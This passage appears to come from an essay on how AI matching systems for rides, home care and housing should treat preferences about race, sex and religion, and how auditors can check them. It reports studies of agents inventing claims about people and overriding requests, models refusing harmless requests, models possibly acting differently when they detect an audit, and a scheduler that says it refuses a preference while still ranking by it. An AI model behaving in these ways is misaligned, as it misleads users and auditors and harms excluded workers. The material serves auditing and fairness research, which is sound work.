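6. Is the option open on equal terms to everyone with the same interest? If it isn't, the company changes the option before offering it.

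The legal question comes first because a good moral argument doesn't exempt a company from a legal ban, and the moral tests behind the other questions remain disputed. Where the law is unsettled, as it is in California for women's ride options, the company's lawyers should record their view and set a date to review it.

A dispatch system with two seconds to match passengers and drivers can't work through six questions, so the company has to answer most of them before launch. The system also can't tell why a particular passenger wants a woman driver, and it shouldn't make her explain, so the company asks what interest such requests usually serve. Some people will use the option for worse reasons, but the fifth question limits how much work their requests can take from other drivers.

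To apply the rule, the system needs a numerical definition of "adequate." Suppose a ride company decides that men must keep at least 95 percent of the trips they would otherwise get. In the earlier example with 100 idle drivers, 20 of them women, and 60 passengers, the app could strictly honor six requests for women, which would leave men with 95.7 percent of their trips. A seventh would take them just below the limit. With 90 passengers, the app could honor 20 requests, one for each woman driver, and men would still keep 97 percent. It could therefore apply the filter fully on a busy Saturday night and treat some requests as soft preferences on a quiet afternoon. This suits an option based on safety because serious assaults are most common late on weekend nights.

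The app could honor some requests for women drivers without giving men fewer trips. With 60 passengers, women would get 12 of the trips by chance, so the app could honor 12 requests and send the other 48 passengers to men. But then it would be using drivers' sex to assign every trip, and only passengers who asked for a woman would get one.

Choosing 95 percent rather than 80 is a moral decision about how much men may lose for women's safety, so engineers shouldn't make it alone. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue that everyone an AI system affects should have a say in how companies design it, including what it optimizes. For a care scheduler, this would include aides as well as clients. The paper suggests using social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences into one decision. This is a reasonable way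 to choose a threshold but a bad way to decide whether clients may exclude Black aides, because a vote would count the prejudice that the rule is supposed to keep out. The company should settle the bans first and consult people about the rest.

### Six requests

The table shows how the rule would apply to the four requests from the beginning, a request for a Black-owned restaurant, and an instruction from a care agency to its own scheduler.

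| Request | What settles it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A woman driver for one trip | Safety, and men keep enough work | Honor |
| A woman driver for every trip | Too few women drivers to go around | Honor softly |
| A white aide | Title VII | Refuse and say so |
| A roommate of the same religion | Two people will share a home | Honor where the law allows it |
| A "safe area" | Crime and traffic figures serve the interest | Substitute |
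| "People like us" | The words have several meanings | Ask |
| A Black-owned restaurant | Owners publish this themselves | Honor |
| "No Black aides in this town", from the agency | Title VII | Refuse and say so |

Under the rule, a passenger can have a woman driver only if matching protects her better than cameras and background checks would. Uber's unpublished experiment gives some reason to think it does, but the company should keep testing this. Offering the choice on equal terms is harder. Uber's American option doesn't do so, because a man who has been attacked by another man can't use it. But if Uber let every man choose a woman driver, men who want to harass women could choose one too. India's rule, which lets all passengers ask for a driver of their own gender, avoids that danger but doesn't help a man who fears other men.

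The system should tell the client who wants a white aide that the agency does not assign aides by race, and offer him the next suitable aide. It should also tell him how to complain if an aide treats him badly. It must not keep his request as a soft preference or infer it from his cancellations. If he replies that he would rather go unwashed, a staff member should talk to him, but the system should not grant an exception.

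Before a roommate service honors a request for someone of the same religion, it must check whether the user will live in the home. It must refuse the request if the user is a landlord letting an empty apartment. A careful company would offer the filter only where courts have accepted that people may choose roommates this way. In those places, the rule would also allow "no parents", because living with a small child changes daily life for everyone in the home. It would not allow "no white people", because race makes no such difference.

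The home buyer's sentence needs two outcomes, since the assistant can measure safety but has to ask what she means by "people like us".

The diner who wants a Black-owned restaurant is choosing where to spend her own money, which American law rarely restricts. In 2020, Google began letting owners label their businesses as Black-owned, so an assistant can search for the label without guessing anyone's race. She wants to support owners who have faced disadvantages, and searching by cuisine or price would not help her do that. Other restaurants lose one customer for one meal. The company should not go further by ranking these restaurants higher for diners who didn't ask for them, or by giving discounts like the ones Arizona challenged.

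Someone will then ask for a white-owned restaurant. If the company refuses, it has to defend treating the two requests differently, and its best argument is that only the request for a Black-owned restaurant helps a group that others have long excluded. A company that doesn't want to make this argument could drop the label for everyone, though that would somewhat hurt the owners who use it. The law also treats a business that wants to deal only with Black owners very differently from a diner. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that a fund's grant contest for businesses owned by Black women probably violated Section 1981, the old statute on contracts. An assistant that picks suppliers for a company should therefore not use the same rule as one that helps diners.

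The agency is the scheduler's operator, the business that runs it, so its instructions normally carry more authority than a client's. But an operator can't authorize what the law forbids. The scheduler should refuse openly, so that a manager doesn't think the instruction is in force. Under OpenAI's Spec, a model should not take it upon itself to enforce the law, so it would not report the agency to the EEOC. The matching program should have no field for an aide's race, because a refusal by the language model is of little use if the agency can type the same exclusion into that program.

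Some operators have good reasons to select workers by a trait. A rape crisis center may need women as counselors, and the software can't check whether this meets the legal test for an occupational requirement. The company could ask a named manager to state the reason in writing and accept responsibility for it. Operators should be free to offer fewer options than the rule allows, unless the law requires an option, as it does in India.

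### Fixed lists and case-by-case judgment

A company could turn the rule into a fixed list of permitted and forbidden requests, or give a language model the six questions and let it judge each case.

A list is predictable because drivers can read it and two clients who make the same request get the same answer. But it is easy to evade. Adecco's code for white Belgian workers, "BBB", would have got past a list of forbidden words, and a client can ask for "someone from around here". Lists also go wrong in cases that nobody foresaw. If a list blocks every request that mentions a disability, the system will turn down a deaf client who asks for a deaf aide because she wants someone fluent in sign language. Matching her with any aide who is fluent in sign language would meet her need.

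A language model can interpret the deaf client's request and may work out what "BBB" means, but it may also give different answers to the same request. Suppose it refuses unlawful requests 95 percent of the time, and each attempt is independent. If a client tries five wordings of his request, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one will be accepted. With ten, the chance is 40 percent. He may also learn which reasons work and claim, for example, that a white aide would be safer.

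Anthropic and OpenAI already combine rules with judgment. In its constitution, Anthropic mostly prefers judgment to rules but keeps a few absolute bans. OpenAI wrote that a model could in theory derive some of its defaults from broader principles, but that doing so during a conversation is impractical and makes the model's behavior harder to predict.

An allocation agent can divide the work more strictly between a language model and ordinary software. The language model talks to the user and fills in a short form recording the trait she mentioned, the task, the place, and whether she wants a filter or a preference. Ordinary software then looks up the outcome in a table the company has approved. A request that fits no row goes to a person, whose decision can become a new row. The user sees the completed form and can correct it.

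This hybrid gives the same answer to everyone whose form is the same. Rewording a demand changes the answer only if it changes what the form records, and the software can keep earlier refusals on file so that a client doesn't start afresh each time. Most remaining errors will come from the model's translation of requests into the form. The model may write "speaks Polish" for a client who wants someone with Polish ancestry. It may also write "Polish ancestry" for a client who wants a Polish speaker, which can lead the system to refuse a preference that it should honor under its own rule.

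To reduce these errors, the company should train and test the model on pairs of requests that sound alike but need different outcomes, such as a request for a Polish aide and a request for a Polish-speaking one. Such pairs would also address Mowshowitz's complaint about examples that are too easy. Zillow's training set lacked lawful questions of this kind.

In the section on illicit behavior in its 2025 Spec, OpenAI told models never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse, because such a question sounds like an accusation and a dishonest user will lie. This seems to conflict with asking users what they mean. But the assistant asks the home buyer what she wants nearby without checking her motives, because it needs the answer to know what "people like us" means as a search.

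### When two countries' laws differ

A company can't avoid differences between countries by applying the strictest law everywhere. If a California court banned same-gender matching and Uber removed it worldwide, the company would comply in California and break the rules in India.

For most of the services discussed here, the law of the place where people meet is a good starting point. A ride app can use the table for the country or state of the pickup location, and a home-care agency can use the one for the client's address. The user's nationality and the location of the company's servers then rarely matter.

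Online services are harder because more than one country's law may apply. Suppose an American parent uses an app to hire a tutor in Poland and asks for a tutor of a particular race. In its 2025 Spec, OpenAI told models to follow applicable law, which may depend on where the developer and the user are. That leaves out where the excluded person lives. The company that runs the app should also check Polish law, since EU law protects people seeking self-employed work. If one country's law forbids acting on the preference and the other's only allows it, refusing satisfies both.

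If one country requires what another forbids, no setting satisfies both, and the company should stop offering that match across the border. The company also has to decide whether to follow every local requirement, since a government might order apps to keep members of a religious minority away from other passengers. OpenAI makes compliance with local law subject to its own basic principles on human rights, and a matching company could do the same. Faced with such an order, it would leave the market or offer a service there that doesn't match people. It should tell users when local law has changed their options, as OpenAI requires its models to do when they omit content for legal reasons.

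### One shared agent or an agent for each user?

More and more people have AI agents that can book a ride or hire an aide for them. The rule could be built into each user's agent or into the shared system that makes the matches.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared using one agent for all users with giving each user a separate agent, in 77 simulated scenarios where users had to share something limited, such as a clinic's calendar. The users' wishes did not concern protected traits, so the study is evidence about how well agents coordinate, not about whether they discriminate.

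In one set of scenarios, groups of 4 to 16 people ordered food or booked a trip together, and one of them had a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The single agent honored the request about twice as often as the separate agents did. In at least 94 percent of completed orders and bookings, someone had sent the request to the finalizing agent, but that agent had the message in its context in only 47 to 67 percent of cases, depending on the model. In most runs, an agent also made a change that violated the request, such as removing an item the person wanted.

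Separate agents also made claims about people that their information did not support. At least one agent did this in more than half of the runs with Claude Opus 5 and in more than half of those with Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 was the judge, so some of the claims it assessed were its own. In a care market, a client's agent might invent a medical reason for his racial preference without his asking it to.

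A check built into the shared platform seems to help more than written rules in the agents' instructions. Telling the Claude agents not to override one another or check out early improved their results, but they still did much worse than the single agent. Paliskara and colleagues then changed the platform so that no agent could check out before reading its messages. When they reran failed scenarios with Claude Opus 5, 73 percent succeeded with this change, compared with 46 percent without it.

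In the clinic, though, separate agents could follow rules that told them exactly what to do, so better instructions were enough. Agents had to find urgent appointments for patients and rebook anyone this displaced. Three specific instructions, such as booking before ending the call, raised the separate agents' success with Opus 5 from 70.5 to 95.3 percent. The single agent reached 84.3 percent without them, though it might also have improved with the same instructions.

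Users' agents can't, however, follow a rule that depends on what everyone else is asking for. A dispatcher can count the requests for a woman driver that evening, but a passenger's agent can't determine whether hers is the third or the thirtieth, or whether men still have adequate work. A user's agent also has a reason to describe her preference in whatever way will succeed, because it is supposed to get her what she wants.

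The shared system should therefore follow the full rule, and users' agents should follow a shorter one. The agents should not pass on a request that is unlawful to act on, or respond to a refusal by canceling matches until the user gets the kind of person he asked for. When a client's agent contacts aides directly, without an agency or a platform, the developer's instructions may be the only rule that applies. Title VII doesn't cover a client who hires a single aide, but OpenAI's fairness rule would still apply to a model that helped him choose.

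If the company puts the rule in one place, a mistake in it affects every worker on the platform at once. But the company can correct that mistake once, whereas it has no control over thousands of personal agents that other companies have built.

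## How could an auditor check that the rule is followed?

An auditor can read the allocation agent's replies to users to see whether it refuses the preferences the rule forbids and honors the ones it allows. The auditor can also check the matches to see whether a preference still has an effect after the agent has refused it, and add up the results over months to see who waits longer, earns less or never gets any work.

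An agent can pass one of these checks and fail another. A care agency's chatbot may tell a client who asks for a white aide that it does not assign aides by race, while the scheduling program still ranks white aides higher for him. Even if both programs ignore his request, Black aides may get less work because of biased ratings.

### Refusing too little and refusing too much

An agent can wrongly agree to a preference it should refuse, such as a request for a white aide, or turn down one that its own rule tells it to honor (a wrongful refusal), such as a deaf client's request for an aide fluent in sign language. An auditor who tests only forbidden requests would give full marks to an agent that refuses every request.

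*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 downloadable language models refused harmless requests and how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. The prompts concerned offensive or dangerous content, not matching. The two error rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). On one set of prompts, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26 percent of the harmless requests but gave unsafe answers to 29.71 percent of the harmful ones, while Llama-3-8B refused 11.12 percent of the harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.30 percent of the harmful ones. Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both measures and Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both, so a company doesn't have to accept more of one error to reduce the other.

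The auditor should also vary the group that a request names. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) tested whether models protect some groups better than others. They took 800 requests for harmful text, such as an essay on why a group should not hold important jobs in technology, and inserted each of 41 groups in turn. They sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

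The models most often refused prompts about Mexicans, Jews and transgender people. They least often refused prompts about Americans, Canadians, the French, Taoists, and men and women in general. The one exception was GPT-4o on gender, where the differences could have been due to chance. The models are now old, but an auditor can easily reuse the method. A scheduler that refuses "no Mexican aides" but accepts "no Canadian aides" violates Title VII by accepting the second request, and a test that named only the most familiar victims of discrimination would miss that violation.

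### How many requests does a paired test need?

In a paired test, an auditor sends two requests that differ in only one trait and compares the results. To check whether an agency honors requests for a woman to help with bathing equally often for white and Black clients, she can send the same request twice, once under a name typical of white Americans and once under a name typical of Black Americans. Without the second request, she can't tell unequal treatment from bad service, as the Bellwood steering case showed.

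Chance alone will produce some difference between the two groups, so she needs enough requests to tell a real gap from luck. Suppose the agency really honors 90 percent of the requests from one group and 80 percent of those from the other. The number she needs in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)²

= 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196,

or about 200. The figure 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent if the groups are in fact treated alike, and 0.84 gives her an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap if it exists. The middle term measures how much the results vary by chance.

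An auditor needs far more requests to detect smaller gaps. She would need about 680 per group to tell 90 percent from 85 percent, and about 3,800 per group to tell 90 percent from 88 percent.

The formula treats the two groups as separate samples. If the auditor compares each request with its twin instead, she can ignore the pairs in which both clients got the same answer, which removes much of the chance variation. Suppose the agency honors only the white client's request in 12 percent of pairs and only the Black client's in 2 percent. The gap is still ten points, but she needs only about 110 pairs to detect it.

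Testing many groups makes a false alarm more likely. With ten independent comparisons, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40 percent. The auditor can lower the risk in each comparison to 0.5 percent, but she then needs about 330 requests per group instead of about 200.

For a preference that the agent must always refuse, the auditor mainly wants to know how often the agent accepts it. If the agent accepted 1 percent of demands for a white aide, 300 independent attempts would have a 95 percent chance of revealing at least one acceptance. Those attempts should use different wordings, including polite ones and codes like Adecco's "BBB", because repeating one sentence 300 times would mostly show how the agent handles that sentence.

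Paired tests on a live service can also do harm. Four hundred false bookings would send aides to empty homes and make real clients wait. The company should give auditors a test mode in which the software goes through every step of choosing an aide but notifies nobody. Auditors can then make a few live bookings, and pay for them, to check that the test mode behaves like the real service.

### When the format changes the answer

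An audit's result can also depend on its format. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested this with 75 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, modeled on campaigns on the fundraising site GoFundMe. Each appeal appeared under names typical of four racial groups and two genders, making 600 versions. Fourteen language models rated the appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked several side by side, and divided $10,000 among the people asking.

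When the models rated appeals one at a time, they scored Black claimants 0.09 of a point higher than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. When the models ranked appeals side by side, Asian claimants came an average of 0.067 places behind white claimants. Hispanic claimants also came slightly behind, though this could be chance, and Black claimants showed no clear difference. The effects are tiny, but an auditor would have found a bias in favor of Asian claimants using only ratings and against them using only rankings.

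The models also behaved differently when the purpose of the test was less obvious. When the appeals in a prompt differed only in the claimants' names, the typical model split the money equally every time. Lukk then gave each claimant in a prompt a different story, rotating the names so that each group told each story equally often. The typical model split the money equally in only 2 percent of the prompts about race, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Some of this rise may be noise, because the measure ignores which group gained, so variation from the different stories can increase it.

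Lukk suggests that the models may have recognized an audit, or that their training data may have included similar prompts. Equal shares may also be the right answer when only the names differ. An auditor doesn't need to determine which explanation is correct. She should test a dispatcher by having it choose among several drivers, as it does in normal use, and scatter the two requests in each pair among ordinary ones.

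The auditor should also make sure that both clients in a pair give the same reasons for their requests. In Lukk's tests, claimants whose trouble had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more than those who had caused it themselves. If only one client in a pair mentions a fall in the shower, the fall may affect the result more than the name does.

An auditor with thousands of matches to review might ask a language model which were fair. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution. The researchers started with answers from 150 people who had imagined being one of four pirates sharing ten items of treasure. They then put the same questions to seven models and collected about 1,500 answers from each model. In some questions, the respondent judged whether the pirate's share was acceptable. In others, the respondent could swap it for another pirate's,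 and the researchers counted a refusal as a judgment that the share was fair.

People judged 73 percent of the shares fair under the first question and 31 percent under the second. Most models also judged fewer of them fair under the second question, but DeepSeek-R1's figure rose from 25 to 46 percent. GPT-5.6 Terra's fell only slightly, from 30 to 26 percent. Across all the questions, the models agreed with the person they were paired with only 55 to 67 percent of the time.

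The large shift among people shows that "is this acceptable?" and "would you rather have hers?" are different questions, and neither is the correct one. An auditor should count minutes, trips and dollars where she can, and ask aides and drivers what they consider adequate work. If she uses a model as a judge, she should choose the question before she sees any results and publish the two together.

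### Replaying the log

Khorramrouz and Levy also counted partial refusals, in which a model wrote the harmful text but added an objection or a disclaimer. A scheduler can similarly object to a client's preference but still use it to rank people. This is harder to notice because only the company sees the ranking, so the client knows only about the objection.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a client asks for a white aide and the chatbot declines, but his message stays in his file. A language model later summarizes the file for the scheduling program, describing him as "particular about caregivers" and a good match for two aides, both white. The program then ranks those two higher. An auditor who read only the conversation would conclude that the chatbot had followed its rule.

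Replaying the company's log can reveal the problem:

1. Select past requests in which the agent refused a preference.
2. Restore the situation at that moment, including the same software version, the aides who were free and the visits that were waiting.
3. Run the assignment again and check that it gives the original match.
4. Delete the refused preference from everything the software reads, and run the assignment once more.
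5. Compare the matches and the scores behind them.

An auditor can delete the preference and run the match again. If the software ignored the preference, the result will be the same. Suppose the software scores aides by their travel time in minutes and picks the lowest score. A Black aide is 12 minutes from the client and a white aide is 15 minutes away. With the client's racial preference on file, the software adds five minutes to the Black aide's score, raising it to 17, and picks the white aide. With the preference deleted, the Black aide's score is 12 and the software picks her.

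The scores matter even if the match stays the same. If the penalty were one minute instead of five, the Black aide would still get the visit, with a score of 13 against 15, and an auditor who compared only the matches would find nothing wrong. But the agency would still be counting a preference it is supposed to ignore, and the penalty could change which aide it sends on the next visit.

Some programs give different results each time they run. The auditor can measure this by replaying the log several times without changing it. If 2 percent of matches differ between identical runs and 8 percent differ once she deletes the preference, the preference probably accounts for most of the six-point difference. She should then check whether the changed visits went mainly to Black aides.

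An auditor can also use replay to check whether honoring a preference changes the result. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 idle drivers are women, so a passenger who doesn't ask has a 20 percent chance of getting one. If the auditor takes the requests for women drivers that the app honored and replays each match with its request deleted, the driver should change from a woman to a man in about 80 percent of cases. If far fewer change, the app may be honoring requests mainly when it would have sent a woman anyway.

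If the client canceled three visits from Black aides after the agent refused him, the program may have learned the same preference from the cancellations. The auditor then has to delete the cancellations as well as his message, and have the company rebuild his profile. She should also replay one match at a time, because a different match would change which aides were free an hour later.

An outsider can send paired requests without the company's help, but she needs the company's log to run a replay. The log must contain everything the software read. If it omits the summary that described the client as "particular", the auditor may see no effect when she deletes his original message and reruns the program on the remaining records.

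### Who ends up with less work?

Replaying a decision with one client's message deleted can't reveal a bias that doesn't come from that message. If customers' prejudice has lowered Black aides' ratings, for example, the ratings will be just as low in the replay. The auditor therefore also has to compare groups of workers over weeks or months, using measures such as offers per hour, hourly earnings, waiting times and distance to each job.

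A group's average can look normal even when some of its members get no work. Suppose every aide has a 10 percent chance of a visit each day. After 30 days, about 4 percent will have had no visits by chance, since 0.9³⁰ is about 0.04. If 15 of an agency's 100 Black aides have had none, chance is an unlikely explanation, even if the other 85 have had enough visits to bring the group's average up to normal.

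A gap in the totals doesn't prove that the agent broke its rule. Men and women may drive at different hours, so the auditor should compare drivers who were working in the same area at the same time. She should be more careful about comparing only drivers with equal ratings. If passengers mark Black drivers down, this comparison hides part of the harm she is looking for, so she should report the gap both with and without adjusting for ratings.

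Checking the rule's limit on lost work is harder, because a ride company has to estimate how many trips male drivers would have had without the women's option. Replaying whole evenings in a simulation with the option switched off gives a rough estimate, but it can't show which women would have stayed at home.

### How Airbnb measures race without recording it

Ride companies already record their drivers' gender, but most platforms don't record race. Airbnb lacked that data when it wanted to know whether hosts turned Black guests away more often than white ones, and in 2020 it launched a measurement program called Project Lighthouse.

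The program measures the race that other people perceive a guest to be, because a host who discriminates acts on that perception. *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) explains how it works. An analyst first counts how often hosts accepted and rejected each guest in the sample. Software then makes the counts *k*-anonymous, which means at least *k* guests share each combination of numbers left in the data.

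In the paper's example, *k* is 2 and there are five guests. Two have one acceptance each, but one has one rejection and the other has two, so the software records the average, 1.5 rejections, for both. Two others already have identical counts. The fifth has 11 acceptances, which would make her easy to recognize, so the software drops her.

The software also replaces each guest's account number with a random one and keeps no record of which number belongs to which guest. It puts the random numbers, first names and profile photos into an encrypted file that only an outside research partner can open. People at the partner, not an algorithm, write down the race they perceive each guest to be and send back the labels with the random numbers. Airbnb joins the labels to the anonymous counts and then deletes the random numbers.

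If everyone with the same counts has the label "white", anyone who knows a guest's counts can still work out her label. The software therefore changes labels at random where necessary, so that every group with the same counts has at least two different race labels. Airbnb deletes the finished data after 30 days.

Anonymizing the data makes the measurements less precise. In simulations with 150,000 to 600,000 booking requests, Basu and colleagues found that anonymization raised the smallest change an experiment could reliably detect by up to 20 percent. Airbnb can make up for this with larger samples, but offsetting a 20 percent increase takes about 44 percent more data.

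*Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse* (Bloomston, Burke and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Airbnb staff, describes a more general check. Each column of data is scored from 0 to 1 on how much of its information survives. In the example with five guests, one of the paper's measures gives 1.00 for acceptances and 0.58 for rejections. An analyst can run this check before the partner labels anyone, and so avoid collecting sensitive data for a study too imprecise to use.

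Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) reports how often guests succeed in booking after they click "Reserve". In 2021, the success rate was 91.4 percent for guests whom the partner perceived as Black and 94.1 percent for those it perceived as white. The 2021 figures come from a random sample of 750,000 requests, a number Airbnb gave in an earlier update. By 2023, the rates had risen to 94.8 and 96.2 percent, and the gap had narrowed from 2.7 points to 1.4.

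Failure rates show less progress. In 2021, 8.6 percent of Black guests' booking attempts failed, compared with 5.9 percent of white guests', so the rate for Black guests was 46 percent higher. In 2023 the figures were 5.2 and 3.8 percent, and the rate for Black guests was 37 percent higher. Much of the narrowing in percentage points occurred because booking became easier for everyone.

Over these years, Airbnb let more guests use Instant Book, which needs no approval from the host, and made pending requests more prominent so that fewer went unanswered. After finding that Black and Latino guests had fewer reviews, it also made reviews easier to get for people traveling together. An earlier change, hiding guests' photos until a host has accepted, had narrowed the gap slightly. Airbnb credits these changes with part of the improvement, but it has not published results that would let outsiders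 separate their effects from other causes.

### Does the audit create the data it should protect?

A serious objection is that a company would have to find out people's race to prove that it doesn't assign work by race. Once the labels exist, a hacker could publish them or a manager could use them. Some people will also dislike having strangers guess their race from a photo, and the guesses will sometimes be wrong.

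Basu and colleagues consider both misuse by insiders and theft by outsiders. Their method prevents an intruder from being certain of a guest's label, but it doesn't remove the risk. If nine of the ten guests who share the same counts are labeled "white", an intruder can still guess right nine times out of ten. Basu and colleagues reply that someone who wants to target a few people by race can already look at their photos, so the main danger is a list of thousands of guests and their labels.

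Most of the audit doesn't need such a list, because the auditor invents the clients in a paired test and a replay mainly compares two runs of the same program. Only the comparison of totals requires the traits of real people, and it can use a sample that the company labels once or twice a year and then deletes. The scheduler never needs access to the labels. With these limits, a large company has little excuse for not measuring, because refusing to collect the data doesn't help an aide whose clients reject her on sight.

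The objection is stronger for small companies. If an agency has 40 aides and four of them are Black, any figure about Black aides' hours reveals a good deal about each of the four. Basu and colleagues write that their standard is not meant for every company. A small agency could rely on paired tests and replay, and an outside auditor could combine its totals with those of other agencies. The agency could also ask aides to state their race voluntarily, although those who distrust it most may be the least willing to answer.

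### What the law requires companies to reveal

The most relevant new law is the European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024). It limits what personal data a platform's automated systems may process and requires an assessment of the risks to workers' privacy. It also gives workers the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). These rules protect self-employed workers as well as employees.

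Member states had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted their laws by the day before the deadline (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*), and Lithuania appears to be the fourth (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). Germany had not published even a draft by late September (Eurofound, 2026, *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive*).

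In a country that has adopted the directive, a driver could learn whether customers' ratings or preferences affect the trips he gets. Platforms must also evaluate, at least every two years, how their automated decisions affect workers, including their equal treatment. Among these laws, this requirement is the closest to an audit of totals. But the directive also forbids platforms to use automated systems to infer workers' racial or ethnic origin. Airbnb's method has people make that inference, so a European platform might be able to copy it, but it would also have to comply with the EU's general data protection law.

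The right to contest a decision helps most when the worker knows about the decision. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, describes freelancers who stay on a marketplace for months while invitations from clients gradually stop coming. Wang asks whether workers and regulators will see harmful decisions clearly enough to challenge them.

The EU's AI Act will add duties for systems that assign work based on people's behavior or personal traits, which it classes as high-risk. Companies will have to check their data for bias and keep automatic logs for at least six months, which would help an auditor replay decisions. The Act also allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. An amendment described in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* deferred these duties, which now begin on December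 2, 2027 for employment systems.

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Employers that use software to screen applicants or choose whom to promote must have an independent auditor examine it every year and must publish a summary. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If the software advances 50 percent of white applicants and 40 percent of Black ones, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio. It also doesn't cover the assignment of shifts, so an audit could show that a care agency's software selects Black applicants at a lower rate, but not which clients the agency sends its Black aides to.

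California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, are more useful for investigating assignments. They require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, so an investigator could request the records behind an aide's lost visits and use them to rerun the decisions. They also make an employer's testing for bias relevant when someone accuses it of discrimination, which gives companies a reason to audit their systems before anyone sues. But the regulations mainly protect employees, so they offer little protection to most ride-hailing drivers.

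Separate privacy regulations in California will cover independent contractors too. From January 2027, they will apply to larger businesses that let software make significant decisions, including who gets which work, with little human involvement. These businesses must tell people beforehand and explain on request how the software reached a decision. A male driver could use this right to ask Uber how his sex affects the trips it offers him.

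None of these laws specifically requires a company to send paired requests or to rerun its matches without a preference it claims to have refused. A scheduler could therefore tell a user that it won't apply a preference, use the preference in its ranking anyway, and still meet every duty to give notice and publish figures until a regulator or a court asked for its logs.
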